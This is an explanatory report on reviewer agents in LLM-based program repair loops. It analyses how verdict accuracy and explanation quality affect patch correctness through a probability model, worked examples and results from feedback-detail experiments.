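# Reviewer agents in LLM program repair: verdicts, explanations and their effect on patches

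## How a reviewer agent works inside a patching loop

Automated program repair uses software tools to correct faults in programs without a person writing the correction. Such a tool takes a faulty program and some evidence of the fault, usually a failing test or a written bug report, and produces a patch, which is a set of edits to the source code. In *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, Martinez and Franch (2026) trace the field from search-based tools such as GenProg, which tries variants of a program until one passes the tests, and constraint-based tools such as SemFix and Nopol, to current systems that rely on large language models (LLMs), which write code in response to a written request.

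The LLM systems differ mainly in who or what controls the work. In *A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair*, Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026) sort 66 of them into four designs. Some developers train a model further on examples of repairs, while others leave the model unchanged and work on the prompt. A procedural system takes the model through steps that its designer fixed in advance, while an agentic system lets the model choose the next step, such as opening a file or running a test. A reviewer agent is an extra model call that runs after the patch is written.

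### The steps of the loop

The generator is the model that writes or revises the patch. The reviewer agent (or reviewer, or critic) judges the patch and comments on it. It may be a different model from the generator or the same model with different instructions, and it often has tools for running code. *SpecRover* (Ruan, Zhang and Roychoudhury, 2024) divides the reviewer's answer into a verdict, which is a binary decision on whether the patch is correct, and an explanation, which gives the reasons and often suggests changes.

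A run begins when the controller, an ordinary program with no model in it, gives the generator a description of the problem and access to the source files. The generator returns a patch. The controller applies it, runs whatever tests exist, and puts the problem description, the patch and the test output into the reviewer's prompt. If the reviewer accepts the patch, the loop ends and the patch moves on to the next stage. If the reviewer rejects it, the controller copies the explanation into the generator's next prompt, and the generator revises the patch or starts over. The loop also ends if it reaches its limit on attempts.

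*STEAM* (2023), an early example of such a loop, handled one-line fixes. The reviewer judged the new line, the developer model wrote another if the reviewer rejected it, and the exchange stopped at approval or after a maximum number of turns. *PATCH* (2025) used a similar exchange between two ChatGPT agents. Newer reviewers receive far more information. In *EviRepair* (2026), a system for repairing security faults, the reviewer receives the working directory, a written model of the vulnerability, a table of checks that the repair must satisfy, the compatibility requirements and the candidate patch. It must re-examine the whole patch at every call and write its findings for a lead agent, without editing the source code.

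Stopping rules have changed as well. *ExecCritic* (2026) replaces the reviewer with a generated test and allows at most five revisions after the first patch. The episode ends as soon as a patch passes. The generator may still submit a failing patch if it judges the test incomplete, too specific or wrong.

### A small example

For example, a Python function `tail(xs, n)` is meant to return the last `n` items of a list, and its code is `xs[-n:]`. The slice `xs[k:]` contains everything from position `k` to the end, and a negative `k` counts back from the end, so `xs[-2:]` gives the last two items. But when `n` is 0, `-n` is also 0, so the slice starts at the beginning and the function returns the whole list instead of an empty one.

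A user reports the fault, and the generator proposes `xs[len(xs)-n:]`. For the list `[1,2,3]` and `n` = 0, the slice now starts at position 3 and correctly returns an empty list. For `n` = 5, however, it starts at −2 and returns `[2,3]`. The old code returned all three items in that case, because Python starts a slice at the first item when a negative start position falls before the beginning of the list. The patch has therefore introduced a new fault, though a narrow one. With three items, it appears only at `n` = 4 and `n` = 5, since from 6 upwards the start is −3 or lower and the slice returns the whole list.

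Suppose that the reviewer rejects this patch, which is the right verdict. The next prompt could then carry any of three messages.

| Feedback in the next prompt | Revision that follows it | Result for `[1,2,3]`, `n` = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| "The patch is incorrect. Write another." | Open: the prompt names no failing input | Depends on the generator's guess |
| "The patch is incorrect. When `n` exceeds the length, the start is negative and Python counts from the end. Keep the start at 0 or above." | `xs[max(0,len(xs)-n):]` | `[1,2,3]`, correct |
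| "The patch is incorrect. A list of three has no last five items, so return an empty list when `n` exceeds the length." | `xs[len(xs)-n:] if n <= len(xs) else []` | `[]`, wrong |

With the verdict alone, the generator has to find the fault itself. It may succeed, perhaps with `xs[-n:] if n else []`, which is also correct, or it may equally rework the `n` = 0 case, which needed no further work. The third review sounds reasonable and points at the right inputs, but it misstates what the function is for. A generator that follows it produces code that fails for every `n` above 3, whereas the first patch failed for only two values. A score for verdict accuracy would still rate all three reviews the same.

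### The jobs of the verdict and of the explanation

The verdict stops the loop, and it can also filter which patches reach a developer. In *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025), a patch must make the failing test pass, satisfy a trained judge based on the Llama model, and clear the automated build and test system before any human reviewer sees it. A single verdict is only a yes or a no, but repeated verdicts can rank candidates. In *Beyond the Verdict*, which covers competition programs, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) call their reviewer, ARBITER, up to eight times on each candidate and choose among those with the most acceptances.

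None of these uses requires an explanation, but an explanation matters when the generator or a maintainer has to act on the review. It narrows the generator's search for a revision. It also gives a maintainer deciding whether to merge a patch a stated reason to check against the code, which is quicker than working out from scratch why the edit should be right.

A verdict can be wrong in two ways. In a false acceptance, the reviewer passes an incorrect patch, such as the first repair of `tail`. The loop then ends, so no later round can fix the error. In a false rejection, the reviewer rejects a correct patch, which then goes through an unnecessary revision or drops out of the ranking. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. When Deng and colleagues added a penalty for false acceptances during training, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 77.8% to 81.0%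 on their harder problems, but the share of correct programs that the reviewer accepted fell from 76.7% to 62.9%. They left the penalty out of the final version.

False rejections are easy to overlook because a strict filter can look accurate when most patches are bad. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit covering 33 studies of how researchers judge patches, reports that ten repair tools ranked a correct patch first in 176 cases, counting each pairing of tool and bug as one case. A filter called PATCH-SIM, which compares how programs execute before and after the patch, reduced that number to 127. Another filter, PRISM, raised it to 185.

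Explanations are harder to score because they can identify the right line but give bad advice about it. Deng and colleagues had three competitive programmers check 400 of ARBITER's diagnoses by hand. Of the 163 correct diagnoses that identified a real bug, 82.2% located its cause and 54.0% suggested a fix, so even a sound explanation often leaves the generator to work out the repair. ARBITER also writes a small program that produces an input meant to break the candidate. This input broke the candidate for 71.6% of the correct diagnoses and 10.3% of the wrong or empty ones, which makes it a partial check on the explanation.

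### Why tests are not enough

A complete set of tests would make the reviewer's verdict unnecessary. Developers rarely have one when a bug report arrives, because a test able to expose the bug would probably have led them to fix it before release. In *iFixR*, Koyuncu, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured this on Defects4J, a standard collection of real faults in Java programs, by removing the tests that developers had added or changed along with each fix. For 365 of the 395 bugs (92%), none of the remaining tests failed on the faulty program. The existing tests for `tail` might likewise cover only `n` = 2, which the original code and every version in the table that names a revision handle correctly.

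The most widely used benchmark for LLM repair reproduces this situation. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) draws its tasks from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. It keeps only those that developers merged, that resolved a reported issue, that changed the project's tests, and that turned at least one test from failing to passing, which leaves 2,294 tasks. A repair system receives the issue text and the code as it stood before the fix, and submits a patch. The benchmark then runs tests the system has not seen. Some failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, and the others are regression tests, which check that other behaviour still works. The issue counts as resolved only if all of them pass.

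The resolve rate is the share of issues that a system resolves in this sense with the single patch it submits. Pass@1 is the same measure for coding problems in general, the share whose single submitted answer passes the hidden tests. Before submitting, a system may write and discard many patches, and a reviewer can help at this stage.

Many published results use one of two subsets of SWE-bench. SWE-bench Lite has 300 tasks, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks that software engineers checked for fairness. The best model in the original experiments, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the full set. By February 2026 the leading score on Verified was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) surveys successors to the benchmark, including versions for other programming languages,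 for issues that include images, and for longer tasks, such as SWE-bench Pro. Yang and colleagues point out that scores under one benchmark name are not always comparable, because the subset, the underlying model, the number of attempts and the information about the fault's location can all differ.

### Passing the tests and being correct

Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes a given set of tests. A correct patch does what the software's users and developers intend on every input it is meant to handle. Any finite set of tests covers only some of those inputs, and Wu and colleagues collect evidence on how often incorrect patches pass.

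One study of 449 tasks examined repair loops in which models wrote their own tests. Of the first patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 passed the generated tests, but 50 of these (21.8%) failed the withheld ones. For GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33.0%) failed. After the models revised their patches against the generated tests, 64 of Claude's 251 accepted patches (25.5%) and 71 of GPT-4o's 198 (35.9%) failed the withheld tests. Revision increased the number of good patches from 179 to 187 for Claude and from 118 to 127 for GPT-4o. But each model had a net gain of 22 accepted patches, and more than half of that gain consisted of patches that failed the withheld tests. Both models are old by now, so the percentages matter less than the mechanism, in which revising against generated tests can add bad patches along with good ones.

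Another study in the audit, PatchDiff, examined 877 plausible patches that three systems had written for SWE-bench Verified. When the researchers ran all of the developers' available tests, a wider set than the benchmark uses, 68 patches failed. They also ran each patch and the developers' fix on the same generated inputs. On these inputs, 260 patches behaved differently from the fix, and 215 of those had passed the wider tests. A difference in behaviour does not always mean that a patch is wrong. The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51, often a sign that the issue did not specify the behaviour in question.

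Human maintainers apply an even broader standard. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written patches. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests. That figure already allows for inconsistency among the maintainers, who accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had merged. They rejected patches for poor style as well as for failing to fix the issue or damaging other code, so the rejection rate is not a rate of faulty patches. The AI systems used models from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their patches after criticism.

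Tests can also reject correct patches. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve reliably, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a working fix fails if it uses a different name. The sample consisted of hard tasks, so 59.4% is not an estimate for all 500. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. It stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation after a second audit. That audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the Pro tasks were broken. Some had tests that were too strict, and others had tests that checked too little, so incomplete fixes could pass.

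Such flaws distort reviewers' scores whenever an experiment treats the hidden tests as the truth. Suppose the hidden tests for `tail` try `n` = 0 and `n` = 10 on a list of three, and the first patch passes both. A reviewer that rejects the patch because it fails for `n` = 5 is right, but the experiment records a false rejection. Deng and colleagues correct for this where they can by counting a program as faulty if an input that is legal under the problem's rules breaks it, even if the official tests had accepted it.

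## A probability model of verdicts and explanations

The fix rate is the share of incorrect programs that become correct after a round of review and revision, and the break rate is the share of correct programs that become incorrect. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a small probability model on these two rates before training their own critic.

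### Two states and two rates

In the model, a program is either correct or incorrect, and its chance of being correct after the next round depends only on whether it is correct now. This makes the process a Markov chain. Xie and colleagues write p_cc for the chance that a correct program stays correct and p_cw for the chance that an incorrect program becomes correct. The fix rate is therefore p_cw, and the break rate is 1 − p_cc.

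If a is the share of correct programs before a round, the share afterwards is

a′ = a·p_cc + (1 − a)·p_cw

The first term counts the correct programs that survive the round, and the second counts the incorrect ones that it repairs. Over many rounds the share approaches a level at which repairs and breakages cancel out. Setting a′ equal to a and solving for a gives

long-run level = p_cw / (1 − p_cc + p_cw)

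or the fix rate divided by the sum of the fix rate and the break rate. For the critic that Xie and colleagues call weak, p_cc is 0.7 and p_cw is 0.15, so the level is 0.15/0.45, or 0.33. For their strong critic the values are 0.9 and 0.3, and the level is 0.75. From a start of 10% correct, the weak critic brings the share to 20.5% after one round and 26.3% after two, and the strong critic brings it to 36.0% and 51.6%.

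The long-run level does not depend on the starting share, so a batch that starts above that level gets worse. With the weak critic, a batch that is 50% correct drops to 42.5% after one round.

Researchers have tested the same equation on models that reconsider their own answers without a separate reviewer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, estimated the two rates from a single round and used them to predict accuracy in later rounds. Across eight models and eight sets of tasks, including HumanEval's programming problems, the predicted curves lay close to the measured ones over five rounds. When they set Llama3-8B's starting accuracy by hand, at values from 0% to 100%, it converged to the same level each time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkovScale*, compared predicted and actual long-run accuracy on five sets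 of mathematics problems and found an average error of 2.88%.

### The simulation and its assumptions

Xie and colleagues used the chain to compare the value of good advice with the value of telling correct programs from incorrect ones. They ran 50,000 simulations, each starting with a program that has a 10% chance of being correct and continuing through a series of revisions. A classifier then labels every version, and the final answer comes from the versions it labels correct. The stronger classifier accepts 70% of correct programs and 20% of incorrect ones, and the weaker one accepts 60% and 30%. For a comparison without critique, they set p_cc equal to p_cw, which makes each attempt independent of the previous one. This is best-of-n sampling, which draws n independent attempts and chooses one by a score or test.

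Success kept rising with more attempts when critique was provided, but soon levelled off without it. The weaker classifier paired with a strong critic could also beat the stronger classifier working without critique.

A short calculation explains both results. Out of 100 fresh attempts, of which 10 are correct, the stronger classifier accepts 7 correct programs and 18 incorrect ones. A random pick from the accepted programs is correct 28% of the time, and making more attempts does not change that proportion. Once the strong critic has raised the share of correct programs to 75%, even the weaker classifier accepts 45 correct programs and only 7.5 incorrect ones out of 100, so a random pick is correct 86% of the time.

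The result depends heavily on the chosen rates, which are illustrative. Xie and colleagues also measured how Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight coding model, performed on competition problems when it criticised and revised its own programs. Its pass@1 rose from 7.88% to 8.36%, because revision repaired the programs for 2.30% of all problems and broke those for 1.82%. Revision therefore repaired about 2.5% of the wrong programs (p_cw = 0.025) and left about 77% of the correct ones correct (p_cc = 0.77). With these rates, the long-run level is about 10%, far below that of the simulated weak critic.

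The simulation also differs from a repair loop in that its classifier only picks the final answer, so every version goes through another revision, even one the classifier would accept.

### Separating the verdict from the explanation

The probabilities p_cc and p_cw, which Xie and colleagues do not divide further, each combine the effect of a verdict with the effect of a revision. Four probabilities separate these effects in a loop that revises only rejected patches. Let s be the chance that the reviewer accepts a correct patch, so that the false-rejection rate is 1 − s. Let f be the false-acceptance rate, the chance that the reviewer accepts an incorrect patch. Let q_c be the chance that a rejected correct patch is still correct after the generator revises it, and q_w the chance that a rejected incorrect patch is correct after revision.

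A correct patch stays correct if the reviewer accepts it, or if the reviewer rejects it and it survives the revision. An incorrect patch becomes correct only if the reviewer rejects it and the generator then repairs it. Therefore

p_cc = s + (1 − s)·q_c

p_cw = (1 − f)·q_w

Putting these into the equation for a′ and subtracting a gives the change that one round makes:

a′ − a = (1 − a)(1 − f)·q_w − a(1 − s)(1 − q_c)

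A round helps only if the first product, the repairs, exceeds the second, the breakages.

The explanation acts through q_c and q_w, but the rejection itself also affects them. A rejection without an explanation still prompts a new attempt, which sometimes succeeds, so the explanation's contribution to q_w is only what it adds to that success rate. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models were told only that their answer to a four-choice question was wrong. Guessing among the three remaining answers would succeed 33.3% of the time. A generator doesn't have a short list of programs left to choose from, so a bare verdict probably helps it less.

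Extra text in the prompt can also lower q_c. In *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026), Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own short Python programs, all of which already passed their tests. Revision broke 28 (7.8%). When the prompt also contained material that another model had written about the task, revision broke 100 (28.0%). No verdict exempted any program from revision, so these figures correspond to a q_c of 0.92 and 0.72. The added material was not a review, but a mistaken explanation could plausibly have a similar effect.

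### A worked example

Suppose a mediocre reviewer with s = 0.6, f = 0.3, q_c = 0.7 and q_w = 0.15 judges 100 patches, 40 of them correct. It accepts 24 of the correct patches and rejects 16, of which 11.2 on average are still correct after revision. It accepts 18 of the 60 incorrect patches and rejects 42, and revision repairs 6.3 of those. The round ends with 24 + 11.2 + 6.3 = 41.5 correct patches, a gain of 1.5.

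If better explanations double q_w to 0.3 and nothing else changes, revision repairs 12.6 patches and the total rises to 47.8. If instead the explanations stay weak but the verdict improves to s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the reviewer sends back only 4 correct patches, of which revision breaks 1.2, and 54 incorrect patches, of which revision repairs 8.1. The total is then 46.9.

The better explanations are slightly ahead after one round but fall behind with further rounds, as the table shows for a loop with no limit on attempts. The third column applies when work on a patch stops once the reviewer accepts it, and the last column applies when the reviewer examines every patch again in every round, as in the original two-state model.

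| Reviewer | Correct after one round | Correct once the reviewer has accepted every patch | Long-run level with repeated review of all patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak verdict, weak explanation | 41.5 | 48.4 | 46.7 |
| Weak verdict, better explanation | 47.8 | 57.9 | 63.6 |
| Better verdict, weak explanation | 46.9 | 73.4 | 81.8 |
| Better verdict, better explanation | 55.0 | 83.0 | 90.0 |

If work stops once the reviewer accepts a patch, the better verdict is already ahead after the second round, by 52.9 to 52.1. Each time the reviewer rejects an incorrect patch, the generator can try again to repair it, and even a 15% chance of success per attempt adds up over several rounds.

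In the extreme case, the reviewer is a sound verifier, a program whose accept or reject decision is always right for the property it checks. If that property is full correctness, s is 1 and f is 0, so the reviewer never rejects a correct patch. With the weak explanations, the example would reach 49 correct patches after one round and 88 after ten. Yang and colleagues derive the general result that accuracy approaches 100% whenever the fix rate is above zero. Both the extreme case and the table assume that q_w is constant across rounds, which favours long loops and therefore the better verdict.

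### Why false rejections cost more at high accuracy

Rejecting an incorrect patch adds q_w correct patches on average, and rejecting a correct patch removes 1 − q_c. For the mediocre reviewer these amounts are 0.15 and 0.3, so the round helps only if the reviewer rejects more than two incorrect patches for every correct one. If 40 of 100 patches are correct, it rejects 42 incorrect and 16 correct patches, so the round helps.

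If a stronger generator supplies 80 correct patches and the reviewer's rates stay the same, the reviewer rejects 14 incorrect patches and 32 correct ones. Revision repairs 2.1 of the incorrect patches and breaks 9.6 of the correct ones, so the number of correct patches falls from 80 to 72.5. To break even, the reviewer would have to accept just over 91% of the correct patches, compared with 47.5% when only 40 were correct.

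The overall fix rate must exceed the overall break rate multiplied by a/(1 − a). Reitich points out that this multiplier rises steeply, from 3 at a starting accuracy of 75% to 19 at 95%. At 95%, no fix rate can make up for a break rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%.

Results from two Llama models show the same effect outside programming. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) asked models to reconsider their answers with no new evidence. Llama-3.1-8B first answered 17.4% of a set of school arithmetic problems correctly. It then fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers and broke 19.1% of its right ones, and its accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points. Llama-3.1-70B first answered 89.3% of a set of yes-or-no reading questions correctly. It also fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers and broke only 5.4% of its right ones, but its accuracy fell by 1.1 points because it had so many more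 right answers than wrong ones that it broke 159 and fixed 122.

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) tested whether a more lenient reviewer would help. A model judged its own answer nine times per round. The strictest rule sent an answer back for revision if any verdict was negative, a middle rule required a majority, and the most lenient required all nine. Stricter rules caught more wrong answers and lenient ones protected more right answers, but under every rule the model broke more answers than it fixed. Changing the threshold is therefore not enough, and the model still needs a reviewer that can tell right answers from wrong ones, or revisions that break fewer right answers.

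### What the model leaves out

The equations use one value of f for every incorrect patch, which assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the generator's. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of incorrect patches. If their errors are independent, 9% of incorrect patches get past both reviewers, but if they miss the same patches, 30% do. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) applies this argument to a generator and a reviewer from the same model family, which share their architecture, training data and reward signal. Without a specification to compare the code with, such a reviewer is likely to overlook the faults that the generator overlooked. An f measured on one generator's patches may therefore be too low for another's.

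The evidence for such overlap comes mostly from multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models' errors coincide more often when the models share a developer or base architecture, and when they are individually more accurate. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that, on one leaderboard, two models that both erred gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Replacing the reviewer with a model from another company may reduce the overlap without removing it.

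The rates can also change from round to round. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) reports that most models lose 60–80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts. Constant rates fit some of the measurements by Xie and colleagues but not others. For Qwen2.5-Coder on the competition problems, the single-round rates predict 9.3% correct after five rounds, and the measured figure was 9.21%. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of more recent problems, the model began at 30.54% and reached 32.14% after one round. The same calculation predicts 37.6% after five rounds, but the measured figure was 29.64%, lower than at the start. The prediction is rough because few programs changed in the first round, but constant rates cannot produce a rise in the first round followed by a fall below the starting point.

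Unequal difficulty produces a similar slowdown even if the reviewer and the generator stay the same. Suppose the average q_w of 0.15 comes from two equal groups of faults, one with a 30% chance of repair per round and one with no chance. Under a perfect verdict, five rounds would repair 42% of the faults, compared with 56% if every fault had a 15% chance, and no number of rounds could repair more than half. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a study of self-repair with GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, reports that recovery depended overwhelmingly on the task. Wang and colleagues tried to estimate a rate for each question, found the estimates unstable, and used averages for each set of problems instead.

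Such averages can mislead when the mix of problems changes. In one of Reitich's arithmetic experiments, a single pair of rates predicted accuracy with an average error of 0.8 percentage points when the mix stayed the same. The average error was 7.1 points when the target set contained problems of only one level of complexity. Using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8 points.

Changing the generator also changes the mix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer mistakes but the remaining ones are harder to correct. In its sample of mathematical errors, 62% of GPT-3.5's were calculation slips, compared with 22% of a DeepSeek model's. If the same holds for code, a better generator raises a and lowers q_w, and both changes make a round of review less likely to help.

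Finally, the equations assume that each revision replaces the previous patch. A controller that keeps every version, as in the simulation by Xie and colleagues, can choose among them at the end, so it may recover a correct patch that a later revision broke. In the worked example, 46.3 of the 100 problems have a correct patch before or after the first round, but only 41.5 have one after it. Recovering the other 4.8 would require choosing original patches that the reviewer rejected, and a selector with the same judgement would probably reject them again.

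## Experiments that vary how much the feedback says

Researchers can measure what an explanation adds to a bare rejection by keeping the checker fixed and changing only the message the generator receives. Most of these experiments use planning puzzles, text games and questions about written requirements, not code repair. They use these tasks because a program can check every answer. The same program produces the message, so the message is true, whereas a reviewer agent's explanation may be false. The results are therefore closer to a best case for explanations than to an estimate of what a reviewer agent would achieve.

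### Planning puzzles

Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, gave GPT-4 problems from Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a plan must rearrange stacks of blocks. Every move has preconditions, such as that a block must have nothing on top of it before it can move. A program called VAL, which is a sound verifier, checked each plan by simulating it. When VAL rejected a plan, GPT-4 tried again, for up to 15 rounds.

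GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 problems with one attempt and no feedback. It solved 37 of 50 (74%) when told only that its plan was invalid, and 43 of 50 (86%) when also told the first impossible move and its unmet preconditions. It again solved 43 of 50 when given a list of all the errors. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that the amount of feedback had minimal influence.

Fifty problems are too few to support that conclusion. The difference between 37 and 43 solved problems is 12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 points worse to 28 points better if the two groups are treated as independent samples. The data are therefore compatible with either no effect or a large one. The fuller message also reduced the average number of attempts from 5.38 to 4.18.

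The other comparison, between no feedback and a bare rejection, is harder to interpret because the number of attempts also differs. The 40% comes from a single attempt and the 74% from up to 15, so the 34-point gain combines the effect of the verdict with the effect of trying again. Separating the two effects requires a group that tries again without receiving any message.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) added that group in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*. They tested GPT-4 on 100 problems from each of four tasks. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the player colours points from a limited set of colours so that no two linked points match. The other two tasks were Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, the same puzzle with unrelated words in place of the usual names for moves and conditions.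 In the added group, GPT-4 received the original question on each attempt, with no record of earlier answers, until a sound verifier accepted an answer or the attempts ran out.

| Task | One attempt | Bare rejection | First error | All errors | Same question, up to 15 times | Same question, up to 25 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 36% | 38% | not tested | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% | 44% |
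| Blocksworld | 40% | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% | 14% |

Asking the same question up to 15 times matched the feedback conditions in graph colouring and came close in Mystery Blocksworld. It produced about 70% of the best gain from feedback in the Game of 24 and about 60% in Blocksworld. Much of the apparent learning from criticism therefore came from a sound verifier picking a correct answer out of many attempts. Repeating the question also uses fewer tokens, because the prompt stays the same length, while feedback prompts grow with every rejected answer. This difference is the argument for comparing 25 fresh attempts with only 15 rounds of feedback.

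In Stechly and colleagues' experiment, adding the first error to the feedback raised accuracy on Blocksworld from 60% to 87%. The 95% interval for that gain, calculated as before, is 15 to 39 points. They report "very little difference" between the three levels of detail, which fits three tasks but not Blocksworld. Their larger sample supports the effect that the 2023 experiment, which used the same puzzle and the same kind of message, was too small to establish.

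### Messages that contain valid choices

In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) found a much larger effect in TextWorld, which generates small text adventure games. Each of their 50 games had three rooms, four objects and a goal that took two steps to reach. The model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and the game executed it. The model could make four calls in total. Every retry prompt included the rejected plan and one of four messages.

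| Message after a rejected plan | Games won by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games won by Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw error, such as "Command 1 is not admissible in the current game state" | 14 (28%) | 8 (16%) |
| Position and text of the failed command | 18 (36%) | 9 (18%) |
| Position, text and up to 12 valid commands, in prose | 35 (70%) | 29 (58%) |
| Position, text and up to 12 valid commands, in JSON | 36 (72%) | 29 (58%) |

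One plan in the experiment was to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The second command failed because the chest was already open. The fuller message listed 12 valid commands at that point, including the exact one for taking the spork from the chest. The model used this command in its next plan and won.

Including the failed command's position and text made little difference, probably because the raw error already gave the position and the prompt already contained the rejected plan. The valid commands were new information that revealed part of the game's state and narrowed the next choice to a dozen options, sometimes including the winning one. JSON did no better than prose containing the same facts.

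Extra attempts did not make up for the missing information. On a subset of 15 games, Qwen won 5 with two calls and 4 with four, six or eight calls when it received the raw error. When it received the valid commands in JSON, it won 8, 11, 11 and 12 games with two, four, six and eight calls. The messages also ranked in the same order when Ray and Goyal let Qwen's output vary at random, so the plateau did not come only from the model repeating its most likely answer.

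Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, obtained a similar result with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. They translated 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine into logic and wrote 65 questions, each about which actions are mandatory in a given state of the machine. A solver, a program that decides whether logical statements can all be true at once, checked each answer against the requirements. The model had up to five chances to repair a rejected answer.

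One requirement, for example, is that an alarm must activate if a bolus (a single dose of fluid) is active and the infused volume exceeds 400 mL. Suppose an answer leaves the alarm off at 450 mL during a bolus. A bare rejection indicates only that the answer is wrong. The next level of feedback adds the violated requirement. The fullest level also adds a counterexample, a complete machine state that satisfies every requirement and contradicts the answer, in this case by having the alarm on.

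Final accuracy was 55.4% with no feedback, 58.5% with a bare rejection, 80.0% with the violated requirements, and 98.5% with the requirements and a counterexample. The last condition produced 12 more correct answers out of 65 than the requirements alone. First-attempt accuracy was between 46.2% and 53.8% in all four conditions, so the differences arose almost entirely during repair. The model repaired 12.1% of its wrong answers without feedback, 10.0% after a bare rejection, about 60% with the requirements, and 97.1% with both.

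The two low figures are partly due to the temperature setting. Hall and Eiers ran the model at temperature 0, which removes most of the random variation from its output. A model given nearly the same prompt then tends to return the same answer, so additional attempts help little. Repeated questioning worked for Stechly and colleagues because the answers varied. With more variation, the model might have done better without the requirement or the counterexample, but the experiment did not measure how much better.

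### Why detail matters in some tasks and not in others

The results disagree partly because only some of the messages contain information the generator lacks. In TextWorld, the model could not infer that the chest was open. In graph colouring, the message might be that points 1 and 3 are linked and both red, but the prompt already contains the link and the colours. Blocksworld lies between these cases. GPT-4 had the rules and could in principle have found the impossible move by following the plan step by step, but the improvement from 60% to 87% suggests that it often failed to.

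The generator must also be able to use the information. Mystery Blocksworld has the same logical structure as Blocksworld, and its feedback messages contain equivalent facts about preconditions. Accuracy was 8% when the feedback included the first error and 10% when it did not, so accurate detail gave no visible benefit on a problem the model could barely solve.

Messages also differ in how much they narrow the model's next choice. Telling the model that its expression equals 12 instead of 24 rules out only that expression. A list of 12 valid commands rules out nearly everything else. A counterexample to a yes-or-no answer leaves only the opposite answer, or shows that the requirements allow it. The closest equivalent in code review is a specific correction or a failing input with its expected output, whereas a comment that the edge cases need work narrows the choice very little.

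The number of retries determines how much of the difference remains. Suppose each retry succeeds 15% of the time after a bare rejection and 30% after a detailed message. The cumulative success rates are then 56% and 83% after five retries, and 91% and over 99% after fifteen. Many retries with a sound verifier can therefore hide most of the value of a good message, provided that the attempts vary and every problem is solvable. When those conditions don't hold, extra retries may add little, as in TextWorld, where success with raw errors stayed flat from four calls to eight. Repair loops usually allow few rounds (*ExecCritic* allows five revisions), so the message can matter more than in the planning experiments, which allowed 15.

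*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) compared feedback with independent restarts, using similar numbers of model calls. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote ordered lists of if-then rules to control an agent, such as a robot crossing a grid with a moving obstacle. A model checker, a program that calculates the probability of each outcome, tested whether the rules met fixed safety and success thresholds. The feedback listed the states in which the rules failed, the rule responsible and the risk of each action, but never the best action. In both conditions, an automatic search then made small edits to the best rule lists.

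On new grids with randomly placed obstacles, rule lists written with feedback met all the requirements on 91.3% of the grids, compared with 77.0% for restarts and 76.2% for the model's first answer. On grids that followed set patterns, feedback reached 89.4%, restarts 75.0% and the first answer 43.1%, though the results varied widely between runs. On a scheduling task based on the Mars Exploration Rovers, the first answer always failed, but restarts and feedback both reached 100%. On shorter Pac-Man games, feedback reached 66.7% and restarts 33.3%. Neither method succeeded on the long Pac-Man games, where the safety threshold at one of the two lengths was only 0.009 above the best achievable value.

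These rule lists are more like programs than a stack of blocks is. Restarts are enough where a fresh attempt often succeeds. On the random grids, restarts gained almost nothing, but the model found a correction when it was given a precise description of the failure.

### Tests of feedback on code

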